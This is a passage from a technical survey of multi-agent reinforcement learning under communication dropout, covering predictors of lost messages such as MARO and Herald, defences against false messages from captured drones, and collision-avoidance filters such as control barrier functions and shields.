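| 60 seconds | 400 m | 1,000 m |

The straight-line forecast is perfect until C turns round, after which it soon becomes less accurate than the frozen report. A model trained on search flights would do better, because it would learn that drones turn at the ends of their strips. It would still be wrong if C had gone home with a faulty battery or stopped to look at a footprint, because A can't observe any sign of either.

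Hu and colleagues compared several simple options in five StarCraft battles, where each message had a 90% chance of being lost, independently of the others. The table gives win rates in percent. In the "forecast" column, the agents used their world model, a network learned during training that predicts how their situation will develop.

| Battle | All messages discarded | Missing messages ignored | Last message reused | World model's forecast | Perfect link |
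|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units | 51.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 36.8 | 81.8 |
| Five mixed units | 50.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 36.0 | 80.8 |
| Three units | 70.9 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 51.6 | 93.0 |
| Five units against six | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| Corridor | 6.1 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 57.9 |

Reusing the last message was sometimes slightly better than ignoring the gap and sometimes much worse. In the five-against-six battle, it was worse than discarding every message. The forecasts were worse than discarding every message in four out of five battles. They probably failed because, as with the straight-line forecast, each guess built on the previous one and the policy kept using the results as if they were accurate.

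A recurrent network can carry information across a gap in messages without an explicit forecast. Wang, Everett and How (2020), in *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication*, tested this with two agents that had to reach a goal at the same moment. Each agent knew its own position and the goal's, but learned the other's position only when the other sent it. Together they could send at most 20 messages over about 100 steps, and when no message arrived, the placeholder (−1, −1) replaced the missing position. The agents used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from earlier steps.

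Agents learned the task when they had a recurrent critic, meaning one with a memory, and adding a recurrent policy made the results steadier. Those with a recurrent policy and an ordinary critic didn't even learn to move towards the goal. Agents use the critic only during training, so in this task memory seems to have helped mainly by giving the policies a better signal to learn from. Memory also made up for having fewer messages, since recurrent agents did better with 20 than agents without any memory did with 200, which was enough for both to send at every step.

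A robot can also keep following its own plan when messages stop. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, each robot generates a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and keeps the rest as a starting point for the next step. During an outage, it continues with that plan and can adjust it to its own latest observation. This is how the four robots mentioned earlier could cope with losing communication for 75% of an episode, although they had trained with uninterrupted communication. A plan made before an outage can't replace communication for long, though. With no communication at all, four-robot teams succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 97% with a working link. The policy also steered four small physical robots through a diagonal swap, but communication was working, so the evidence about outages comes only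 from simulation.

### MARO

Santos and colleagues published MARO (multi-agent observation sharing under communication dropout) in 2022–23. It explicitly predicts missing observations. It resembles imaginary play, except that a network learns how teammates' observations change instead of relying on a given model of their movements. Later methods either build on MARO or use it for comparison.

The policy takes in everyone's observations, $o_t^{1:n}$, and trains on a perfect link. Alongside it, an LSTM learns to predict how each observation will change by the next step:

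$$\Delta_t^{1:n} = o_{t+1}^{1:n} - o_t^{1:n}.$$

For each agent $i$, the LSTM produces a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, probability distribution, $q_i$, over the change $\Delta_t^i$. It bases this on the current observations and on $h_t$, its running summary of earlier ones. Given these inputs, the model treats the agents' changes as independent, so the probability of the whole team's change is the product of the individual ones. Training adjusts the LSTM's weights to make the changes that really happened as probable as possible, by minimising the loss at each step,

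$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i(\Delta_t^i).$$

For a single number with predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each term works out as

$$\frac{(\Delta - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \text{constant}.$$

An error adds more to the loss when the predicted spread is narrow, and the $\log\sigma$ term discourages the network from making every spread wide.

When the team is deployed, each agent gets its own copy of the LSTM and does the following at every step:

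1. Its copy predicts everyone's current observations from the previous estimates.
2. The agent replaces these predictions with real values wherever it has them, which always includes its own observation.
3. The policy chooses an action from the completed set.
4. The completed set goes back into the LSTM for the next prediction.

During a long outage, the LSTM bases its predictions on earlier predictions, so errors can build up. The copies' predictions can also diverge. If drone A receives a message from C and drone B doesn't, A and B will act on different estimates of where C is.

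Santos and colleagues compared MARO with four alternatives: agents that used only their own observations, zero-filling, message dropout during training, and dropout with flags that marked which observations were missing. MARO matched or beat all four in 22 of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four learning algorithms. The table below gives a selection of average returns. Each episode's chance of receiving a teammate's observation was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, except in the last column, where agents always received everything.

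| Task and algorithm | Own observations | Zeros | Dropout | Dropout with flags | MARO | MARO trained with dropout | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee, QMIX | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −29.1 | −28.8 | −26.0 | −23.6 |
| Four agents, four landmarks, QMIX | −1132.6 | −1146.4 | −1024.6 | −1014.0 | −850.0 | −945.6 | −796.9 |
| Foraging, IQL | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
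| Foraging, QMIX | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Foraging, MAPPO | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns separately and treats its teammates as part of the environment. All the policies had recurrent layers, so the comparison shows what prediction adds to memory. In HearSee with QMIX, prediction added almost nothing beyond dropout. In the landmark task, where each agent can observe positions along only one axis, it closed about three quarters of the gap between dropout and full sharing.

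MARO lost in two combinations, foraging with IQL and foraging with QMIX. Its return fell there when few observations arrived, and Santos and colleagues think this is because the policy had never had to act almost entirely on predictions. Randomly replacing real observations with predictions during training made MARO perform as well as dropout. The same change made it worse in the landmark task with QMIX and almost destroyed its performance in foraging with MAPPO, where ordinary dropout had already failed. Engineers therefore need to test dropout with their own task and algorithm.

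The flags also had mixed effects. They helped consistently in a two-agent version of the landmark task, raising the MAPPO return from −181.1 to −163.5, but made little difference or slightly hurt performance in many other combinations.

### Weighting the predictions that matter

MARO's loss weights every moment of training equally. Early in training, agents explore at random and follow poor policies, so the predictor learns to predict behaviour the team will later abandon. Kafadar and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 with Value-Aware MARO, which gives more weight to moments when the agents did better than expected.

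Their measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which many learning algorithms already calculate. It combines the critic's errors over the current and later steps,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step turned out better than the critic had forecast. The new loss multiplies MARO's loss at each step, $\mathcal{L}_t$, by a weight:

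$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[w_t \mathcal{L}_t\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\max(0,\, 1 + \lambda \hat{A}_t)}{\mathbb{E}_{t'}\left[\max(0,\, 1 + \lambda \hat{A}_{t'})\right]}.$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 1$. If three steps have advantages of +1, 0 and −1, their weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the predictor learns most from the first and nothing from the last.

To motivate the formula, Kafadar and colleagues asked how the predictor's loss changes when the policy takes a small step towards higher reward. A first-order approximation multiplies the loss by

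$$1 + \alpha \hat{A}_t \lVert \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the size of the step. They then replaced everything in front of $\hat{A}_t$ with the constant $\lambda$, although the squared term varies from moment to moment. The result is a reasonable heuristic, and only experiments can show whether it works.

The experiments used MAPPO on five tasks from the MARO study. These are the average returns when no observations arrived and when 20% did:

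| Task | MARO, none arrive | Value-Aware, none arrive | MARO, 20% arrive | Value-Aware, 20% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −102.6 | −37.5 | −35.9 | −26.3 |
| Two agents, two landmarks | −213.8 | −188.9 | −171.4 | −163.5 |
| Four agents, four landmarks | −1264.4 | −1133.6 | −981.7 | −937.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −422.0 | −424.6 | −421.5 | −423.5 |
| SpeakerListener | −27.0 | −27.4 | −26.6 | −29.0 |

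Kafadar and colleagues report that, under heavy loss, returns rose by more than 20% on average and variance fell by an average of 64.7%. Both figures match averages over the first three tasks in the table, where ordinary MARO's performance dropped sharply. HearSee accounts for most of the gain in returns, and without it the average gain is about 8%. The 64.7% matches the fall in standard deviations, so the variance itself would have fallen by more.

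In the other two tasks, where there was little to improve, the new loss made little difference or gave slightly worse results. In SpreadBlindfold, where three agents know only their own positions and those of the landmarks, ordinary MARO scored −422.0 with no communication and −423.4 with full communication.

Besides the change in loss, Value-Aware MARO's predictor trained on batches of 10 and the original's on batches of 32, which might explain part of the difference. In HearSee, the "See" agent can't work out where a randomly placed landmark is without ever receiving a message. Its good score in silence therefore probably depends on sharing observations at the first step, as in the original MARO experiments. A team launching into jamming couldn't do this.

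### Adding prediction to trained agents

MARO's policy has to take in every agent's observations, and training a new policy takes a lot of resources. To avoid that, Hu and colleagues added Herald, the module mentioned earlier, to their trained StarCraft agents. They presented it in November 2026. Herald sends no extra messages and has three parts for handling lost ones.

The encoder prepares an entry for each teammate. The entry contains the message (or a learned placeholder if none arrived), a flag for whether the message arrived, the number of steps since the last message arrived, and the sender's identity.

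The tracker combines these entries into a running summary of the team. It uses Mamba-3, a recurrent design whose memory stays the same size however long the mission lasts. Stored information fades at a rate that depends on the input, and part of it rotates over time, so the memory reflects how long ago each piece arrived.

The predictor estimates each missing message from the tracker's summary and any messages other teammates have just sent. It gives a probability for every possible value of each variable in the message, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 for the message as a whole.

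The agents combine messages with attention, which gives each message a share of influence according to a relevance score $s$. Herald adds $\log c$ to the score of a predicted message, which multiplies its influence by $c$ before the shares are scaled to add up to one:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_k c_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Herald leaves messages that arrive unchanged and gives them full confidence, $c = 1$, so adding it can't make the team worse on a perfect link. Suppose drone A has its own information and B's message, both with $c = 1$, plus predictions for C with $c = 0.5$ and D with $c = 0.1$. If all four are equally relevant, their shares are about 38%, 38%, 19% and 4%.

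Training has two stages:

1. The original team plays 240 episodes on a perfect link. The trainer then deletes messages from the recordings, and Herald learns to restore them. Its loss penalises errors in the messages, errors in the team summary that the agents calculate from them, and confidence that doesn't match the quality of a prediction. The target for $c$ is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the prediction's error, so a perfect prediction should get a confidence of 1.
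2. The team plays another 240 episodes with Herald running on a lossy link. Herald's mistakes lead the agents into situations that the first recordings didn't contain, and it learns from these too. A quarter of the training data still comes from the first stage so that Herald doesn't forget it.

The first stage must come before the second because an untrained Herald would produce arbitrary messages and the team would lose almost at once. Leaving out the second stage lowered the win rate in the corridor battle by five percentage points.

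This table gives win rates in percent at 90% loss:

| Battle | MARO's predictor | MATCH's predictor | Herald | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units | 76.0 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Five mixed units | 51.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Three units | 84.5 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Five units against six | 0.8 | 15.2 | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| Corridor | 41.6 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 57.9 |

On a link with a mean outage of ten steps, Herald kept an average of 92.1% of the win rate achieved on a perfect link, ranging from 77% in the battle of five against six to more than 98% in the battle with three units. These results don't show that Herald would beat the full versions of MARO or MATCH, which normally train a policy alongside the predictor. Hu and colleagues attached only the predictors to their existing agents so that every method had the same policies.

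The tracker is small, with about 1.4 million weights. A transformer, the design behind most language models, won slightly more battles in the same role (53.4% in corridor) but needed nearly 20 times as much computation per step. For a drone with limited power, the smaller tracker seems the better choice.

Herald also worked at loss rates it hadn't trained on, from 60% to 97.5%, and on a bursty link. However, the bursts were mild, making the mean outage 1.43 times as long as under independent loss, or about 14 steps instead of 10 at 90% loss. These tests give little indication of how Herald would perform on the bursty link described earlier, which also has 90% loss but a mean outage of 50 steps.

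### How far to trust a prediction

In Value-Aware MARO, the policy receives predictions in the same form as real observations, with nothing to mark them as guesses. A policy trained only on a perfect link can therefore be used, but it acts on a prediction made after a minute of silence exactly as it would on a fresh report.

The danger is greatest when a teammate could have done one of two very different things. Suppose C has reached a point from which it is equally likely to go 300 metres north or 300 metres south. A Gaussian has a single peak, so MARO's predictor can do no better than centre it halfway between the two, where C almost certainly isn't, and make it very wide. A policy that received the width could account for the uncertainty, but one that receives only a position may plan around a drone in the wrong place. Herald can give both possibilities a high probability and, if its confidence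 is low, reduce the effect of the whole message.

In corridor, Herald's win rate was about eleven points higher than those of MARO's and MATCH's predictors. Removing the part of the loss that trains confidence lowered Herald's win rate there by less than five points, so much of the lead must come from better predictions. The method needs agents that combine messages by attention. A policy whose input is a fixed list of coordinates has no place to apply the confidence, so engineers would have to add it as an extra input and retrain.

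### Why a false message can be worse than a lost one

So far, every message that arrived has been genuine. If a report from drone C goes missing, another drone may search C's strip a second time. But if the drones receive a false report that C has finished the strip, none of them will search it, and the walker may be there.

A false message can also do lasting damage. Hu and colleagues point out that once an agent accepts one, it distorts the history the agent uses to interpret later messages. A predictor that starts from a false position will keep producing false positions until a genuine message corrects it, which could take a long time during an outage. False messages are harder to detect when the messages are learned, because learned messages are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, and a person reading them would notice nothing odd.

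*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm from false messages in simulated tasks. Under strong attacks, agents without a suitable defence sometimes earned less reward than agents that had never communicated. One kind of adversarial training, in which agents practise against a learned attacker, protected them no better than ordinary training.

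### What authentication settles

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message's contents, and the receiver checks that the tag matches. An outsider without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new or altered message. If the tagged contents include a counter or a timestamp, the receiver can also reject an old message that someone has recorded and sent again.

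Tags take up space on a limited link, and a common length is 128 bits. The underwater vehicles described earlier each have an average of 250 bits per second. A position with a timestamp takes 128 bits, so a full tag brings the total to 256, slightly over the limit. The vehicles could use a shorter tag, which is easier to guess, or report a little less often.

An authenticated message can still be false. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker who has taken over an agent can change its messages before it sends them, even when strong encryption protects the channel. A captured drone still has its keys, so its messages pass every authentication check. Messages from an uncompromised drone whose positioning receiver has failed also pass. On a working link, the operator could tell the team to stop accepting a captured drone's key, but during an outage that instruction may not get through. The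 team then has to judge messages by their contents.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' method, Ablated Message Ensemble, guarantees that a limited number of false messages can't control an agent's decision. The method works without identifying which messages are false.

During training, the agent acts on a random subset of $k$ messages at each step. After training, it runs the same policy on every possible subset of size $k$. It then takes the most common action if it is choosing from a list, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

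Suppose $M$ messages arrive and $F$ of them are false. The number of subsets containing at least one false message is

$$\binom{M}{k} - \binom{M-F}{k}.$$

If the winning action has more votes than this, at least one entirely genuine subset must have voted for it. The agent is then certain to take an action that genuine messages could have led to. For numerical actions, the guarantee requires genuine subsets to be in the majority:

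$$\binom{M-F}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{M}{k}.$$

This is possible only when fewer than half of the messages are false. The result then lies between the lowest and highest values that genuine subsets support.

With eight messages, two of them false, and $k = 2$, there are 28 subsets. False messages affect 13 of them, leaving a majority of 15 with only genuine messages. With $k = 3$, only 20 of 56 subsets would be genuine, so the guarantee for numerical actions would not hold. Smaller subsets give more protection but less information for each decision.

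Sun and colleagues tested the method with $k = 2$ on nine agents collecting food and, separately, on ten agents managing stock. With one or two false messages, rewards stayed close to those without an attack. With three, which is beyond the guarantee, the agents still did better than agents using the other defences.

The guarantee is harder to maintain in a search team of four drones. Drone A receives at most three messages, so it can outvote one false message if it uses subsets of size one and both genuine messages arrive. If one genuine message is lost, the false message is one of only two and the guarantee no longer holds. If each message independently has a 90% chance of being lost, all three arrive in only one step in a thousand. An opponent who controls a captured drone and can also jam the honest ones is in an even stronger position.

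Voting also depends on honest messages overlapping. If only one drone has found a footprint, its true report is in the minority, and the other drones may vote to carry on as before. The guarantee for numerical actions is also limited, because a value between two good actions isn't always good. Suppose one genuine message leads A to steer left around a mast, another leads it to steer right, and a false one leads it to fly straight on. The median action then takes A into the mast.

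### Herald's verifier

Herald includes a verifier that checks each message before it enters the tracker's memory. The verifier uses the team's history and the receiver's own observation to predict what the sender's message should contain. It measures how far the real message differs from that prediction and how uncertain the prediction was, because a large difference is suspicious only when the prediction was fairly certain.

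The verifier turns these measurements into a trust score between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the score by comparing the message with others that arrived at the same step, giving less weight to those with low scores. If the final score is below 0.5, Herald discards the message and predicts a replacement, as it would for a lost message.

Hu and colleagues tested the verifier in the corridor battle at 90% loss, where Herald wins 52.5% of the time without an attack. They tried three kinds of false message: genuine messages with random changes, old genuine messages sent again, and genuine messages with changes designed to alter the receiver's action as much as possible. The designed changes did the most harm, even when they were few and rare, but they required detailed knowledge of the receiver's internal state. Old messages did the least harm. The verifier restored much of the lost performance,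 even when false messages were more frequent than in training and when teammates were hijacked, which it had not been trained on.

With light random changes to the messages, however, the team sometimes did better without the verifier than with it, and even better than with no attack. In these tests, false messages always arrived, while genuine ones arrived only 10% of the time. A message with 10 of its 33 variables changed still contained 23 correct ones, which the team lost when the verifier rejected it. On a very poor link, an agent may therefore lose more by rejecting partly wrong messages than by accepting them.

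The tests were also easier for the verifier than field conditions would be. Hu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each kind of attack and used the matching one in each test, whereas a real team wouldn't know which kind to expect. The calculated changes were designed to mislead the policy, but none of the attacks was also designed to get past the verifier, which, unlike voting, comes with no guarantee.

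Both defences are likely to have trouble with a true report of something unexpected. A report of a footprint is unlike a drone's usual messages, so a verifier trained on routine flights might replace it with a prediction that the drone is still searching its strip. One remedy would be to send such reports as a separate, authenticated type of message and have the nearest drone check the site before the whole team changes its plan. A true report would then still be investigated, and a false one from a captured drone could divert only one teammate.

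Orders from the operator need different treatment again. With only one operator, the drones have no other messages to outvote a false order, and a genuine order to stop may be unlike anything they have received during the flight. It seems safer to rely on authentication for orders and exempt them from any filter that rejects unexpected messages.

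## Preventing collisions and other harm while agents cannot coordinate

Prediction and voting help a team choose sensible actions during an outage, but they don't rule out a collision, and neither does a high average reward. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to swap places on small maps. Each agent earned 100 points when both had arrived and lost 30 in a collision. On one map, the average return was 89.9 with a safety filter and 90.0 without one, yet the filtered agents never collided and the unfiltered ones collided about 12 times in 100 test runs. Twelve 30-point penalties lower the average over 100 runs by less than four points, so the return barely reflects the collisions.

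Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives the example of driverless cars. No time saving could justify a crash, so the penalty would have to be infinite, but rewards on that scale disrupt training. The cars would also have to crash during training to learn from the penalty. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports that making safety a constraint on the whole team cut unsafe behaviour by up to 50%.

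A safety filter checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that could break a stated condition. Some conditions concern only the agent, such as staying under a height limit or out of a no-fly zone. The filter can enforce these throughout an outage, provided the agent knows its own position. Keeping clear of a teammate is harder because it depends on the teammate's current position.

### How far apart silent drones must stay

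Suppose drone A is flying at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its neighbour C can fly at up to 10 m/s in any direction and has been silent for 3 seconds. If A brakes now, it will stop in 2 seconds, after 10 metres. By then C's last report will be 5 seconds old, and C may be up to 50 metres from the position it reported. To be sure of stopping before the two could collide, A must brake while that position is at least 60 metres away, plus the size of the two vehicles.

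In general, if C has been silent for a time $\tau$, the margin is

$$D(\tau) = v_C\left(\tau + \frac{v_A}{a}\right) + \frac{v_A^2}{2a} + s,$$

where $v_C$ is C's top speed, $v_A$ is A's speed, $a$ is A's braking and $s$ allows for the vehicles' size.

| Time since C's last report | How far C may have moved by the time A stops | Margin, plus vehicle size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 m | 30 m |
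| 3 seconds | 50 m | 60 m |
| 10 seconds | 120 m | 130 m |
| 20 seconds | 220 m | 230 m |
| 50 seconds | 520 m | 530 m |

A filter that treated C's three-second-old report as current would keep a margin of 30 metres, half of what A needs. If the drones search strips 200 metres apart, A has to stop after 17 seconds without a report. On the bursty link described earlier, where the mean outage lasts 50 seconds, the team would spend much of its time hovering. Stopping protects A only if C follows the same rule, since otherwise C could fly into A while A hovers.

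A sensor can replace the missing reports. If A continuously detects C with a camera or with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, then $\tau$ is close to zero and a detection range of 30 metres plus vehicle size is enough. Every tenth of a second between detecting C and braking adds two metres to this range, because each drone moves one metre in that time. A language model that takes four seconds to answer would add 80 metres, so the filter has to be a small, fast program.

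### Control barrier functions

Braking at the last moment is abrupt, and the calculation gets complicated with several neighbours. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or more in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. If $F(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $u$, then $h$ has to satisfy

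$$\sup_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \nabla h(x) \cdot F(x,u) \;\geq\; -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of actions the vehicle can take, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The product $\nabla h(x) \cdot F(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$. In effect, some available action must always keep $h$ from falling too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as $h$ reaches zero. If $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ and the vehicle always takes such an action, then $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe.

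For example, a drone that can brake at up to 5 m/s² might have to stay at least 20 metres from a mast. If $d$ is its distance from the mast, then $h = d - 20$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the drone may approach at up to 10 m/s from 40 metres away, 5 m/s from 30 metres and not at all from 20. Following this limit from 40 metres inwards takes braking of at most 5 m/s², which the drone can manage. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the drone could still be approaching at 10 m/s when it is 25 metres away, and full braking would stop it only 15 metres from the mast. The barrier therefore has to take the vehicle's physical limits into account.

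In flight, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies the inequality:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2.$$

When the hazard is a moving teammate, $h$ depends on the teammate's current position and often its velocity. If the drone has only an old position, the filter keeps it away from a place the teammate has already left. Several methods avoid this problem by assuming that nearby agents can always communicate. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) assumes a link between any two agents within a set distance of each other, and *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (2025) makes a similar assumption. However, jamming can break the link between two drones when they are about to collide.

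Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, allow for old information. Each agent $i$ forecasts where a silent teammate $j$ would be if it had flown straight on, and puts a sphere around that forecast $\hat{p}_j$ with radius

$$r(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} u_{\max} \tau^2,$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the teammate's greatest possible acceleration. The teammate must be inside the sphere, because no permitted acceleration could have taken it further from the forecast. The barrier

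$$h_{ij} = \lVert p_i - \hat{p}_j \rVert^2 - \left(r(\tau) + d_{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

then keeps agent $i$, at position $p_i$, at least a distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ outside the sphere.

Book and Bradley prove that agents following this rule never come closer than $d_{\text{safe}}$. The proof requires that each agent always has an action that satisfies the inequality, and that a new message never reveals a teammate already approaching too fast. Long silences can make the first condition fail, because the sphere soon fills the available space. In their simulations, with a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and silences of up to five seconds, the radius could reach 18.75 metres. The vehicles' top speed was only 2 m/s, so in five seconds none could get more than 10 metres from its last reported position. Including the speed limit in the calculation would leave the other agents more room.

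To keep silences short, each agent sends its position when it estimates that a teammate needs it, and at least every five seconds. In 300 simulated chases with 8 to 16 pursuers, no pursuers using this method collided. They sent 77.5% fewer messages than pursuers that reported at fixed intervals or after a large enough change in their own state. Those pursuers had no collisions either, and the simulated network was ideal, so the results don't show how well the method works during an outage. Teams that exchanged no messages did have collisions, but the experimenters had also turned off the safety controller for those teams.

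### Learned barriers for large teams

Designing a barrier by hand is difficult when vehicles move in complicated ways and have many neighbours. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, trained a neural network to act as one. It treats the team as a graph, with an edge from each agent to everything it detects within a fixed radius. Every agent applies the same function to its own neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$, which consists of itself and the nearest things it detects, and the team has to satisfy

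$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\,\dot{x}_j + \alpha(h(x_{\mathcal{N}_i})) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The sum includes the neighbours' movements $\dot{x}_j$, so an agent can't satisfy the inequality on its own. GCBF+ therefore gives every agent the same policy and trains them together. In flight, an agent needs its neighbours' relative positions, and for most vehicles their velocities, but no messages about what they intend to do. Training repeats three steps:

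1. The agents follow the current policy in simulation. The trainer labels a state safe if the policy avoids collisions for a set number of further steps, usually 32, and unsafe if a collision has occurred.
2. The barrier network learns to give positive values to safe states and negative values to unsafe ones, with a penalty wherever the inequality fails.
3. The policy learns to imitate the safe actions closest to a simple goal-seeking controller. A central program calculates these actions with everyone's information.

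Zhang and colleagues prove that a function meeting their conditions everywhere keeps a team of any size safe. Training checks only the states it samples, so the proof doesn't cover the trained network. They consider formal verification of that network difficult, if not impossible. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) lists several methods for verifying some learned barriers, including exact verification for networks built from ReLU units, a simple and common type of artificial neuron. A graph network for a large team is likely to be much harder to verify.

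The evidence for GCBF+ itself therefore consists of measured collision rates. After training with eight agents, it kept over 80% of agents free of collisions in simulations with more than 1,000. At 80%, about 200 of those agents would collide. Six small physical drones also swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, which, if the trials were independent, is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per trial. These flights would have failed in an outage, because a laptop calculated the drones' actions and sent them by radio, and an external system tracked their positions.

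*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the idea by building in symmetry, so that rotating the whole scene rotates the actions with it. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) uses a graph barrier for neighbourhoods that change as agents move, and *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) combines a discrete-time version with reinforcement learning. The barrier in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) holds against any movement by an adversary, so it doesn't need every neighbour to cooperate, but it does need to know where the adversary is.

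Some guarantees are probabilistic. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026), drones switch to a backup policy when the barrier fails to preserve their margin. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the chance of such a failure between agents $i$ and $j$, and the backup succeeds with probability $p_B$, the chance of no collision is at least

$$1 - (1-p_B)\sum_{(i,j)} \rho_{ij}.$$

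Four drones form six pairs, so with a 1% chance of failure for each pair and a backup that works 90% of the time, the safety guarantee is 99.4%. According to the paper, agents often have to agree on their backup policies in advance. For a team facing outages, that means before launch.

### Splitting a shield among agents

A shield is a safety filter for agents that choose from a list of actions. Software calculates it in advance from a simplified model of the environment by finding which actions always leave a way to avoid forbidden states. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) used a central shield for the whole team, and also separate shields for parts of the map, which agents asked to join or leave as they moved. Both kinds must receive the agents' proposed actions and correct them before the agents act, so they can't work during an outage.

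Suppose two network defenders each guard one of a pair of servers, and the service needs at least one server running. A defender can isolate its server to contain an intruder, but if both do so at once, the service stops. Three of the four combinations are safe. The 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues splits such a shield as follows:

1. It picks one safe combination, such as both servers running.
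2. It considers giving the first defender another action, isolating its server. Every combination this allows is safe, so it accepts the action.
3. It considers the same action for the second defender. This would allow both to isolate at once, so it rejects the action.

The first defender now has what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way". The service never stops, even if neither defender hears from the other. But if the intruder is on the second server, the second defender has to leave that server running, even though isolating it alone would be safe. As *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, splitting a shield excludes combinations of actions that are safe only if agents coordinate.

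In the place-swapping tests, each agent had five actions, giving 25 combinations. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 combinations, and the split shield allowed 22.07. The average loss is small, but it occurs mostly when agents are close to each other, which is when a wider choice would help most.

The guarantee of zero collisions holds only if the model is correct. Melcer and colleagues found serious bugs in several of their own models before one worked. Models also grow quickly. The original shield for two agents had 71,130 states before simplification, and the number tends to grow exponentially with team size. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers learn shields without a model, but only for agents that can observe everything.

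The 2022 method also requires both agents to observe the same safety information. The 2024 method drops this requirement. It lists the ways of splitting the shield in each situation, then uses a solver for large logic problems to find a combination that leaves every agent a safe action whatever that agent observes. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case, so the method sometimes fails to find a shield even when one exists.

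One of its tests, Flashlight, resembles intermittent contact. Two agents have to move at every step, so they can't stay safe by stopping. They can observe only adjacent squares, except when one turns on a light that reveals the other up to five squares away. The light then has to recharge. These are the average returns on a six-by-six grid:

| Steps to recharge | Shield without memory | Shield with one step of memory | No shield | Collisions per 100 episodes without a shield |
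|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

The shields rule out collisions at every recharge time, but the agents' returns fall as they go longer between sightings. Memory helps because an agent that has just located its teammate knows which squares the teammate can't yet have reached. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida also criticise filters without memory. They have developed a formal language for specifying safe team behaviour without communication.

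### Planning trajectories when messages arrive late

Filters mostly check the next action, while a trajectory planner computes a path several seconds ahead. Drones that share their planned paths can fly closer together, because each can plan around the others. If messages are delayed, however, drones A and C can each start on a new path that looks clear and detect only afterwards that the two paths cross.

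Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, prevent this by making each drone wait before it commits to a new path:

1. The drone calculates a new path that avoids all the paths it has received.
2. It checks the result against any paths that arrived during the calculation, then broadcasts it as a proposal.
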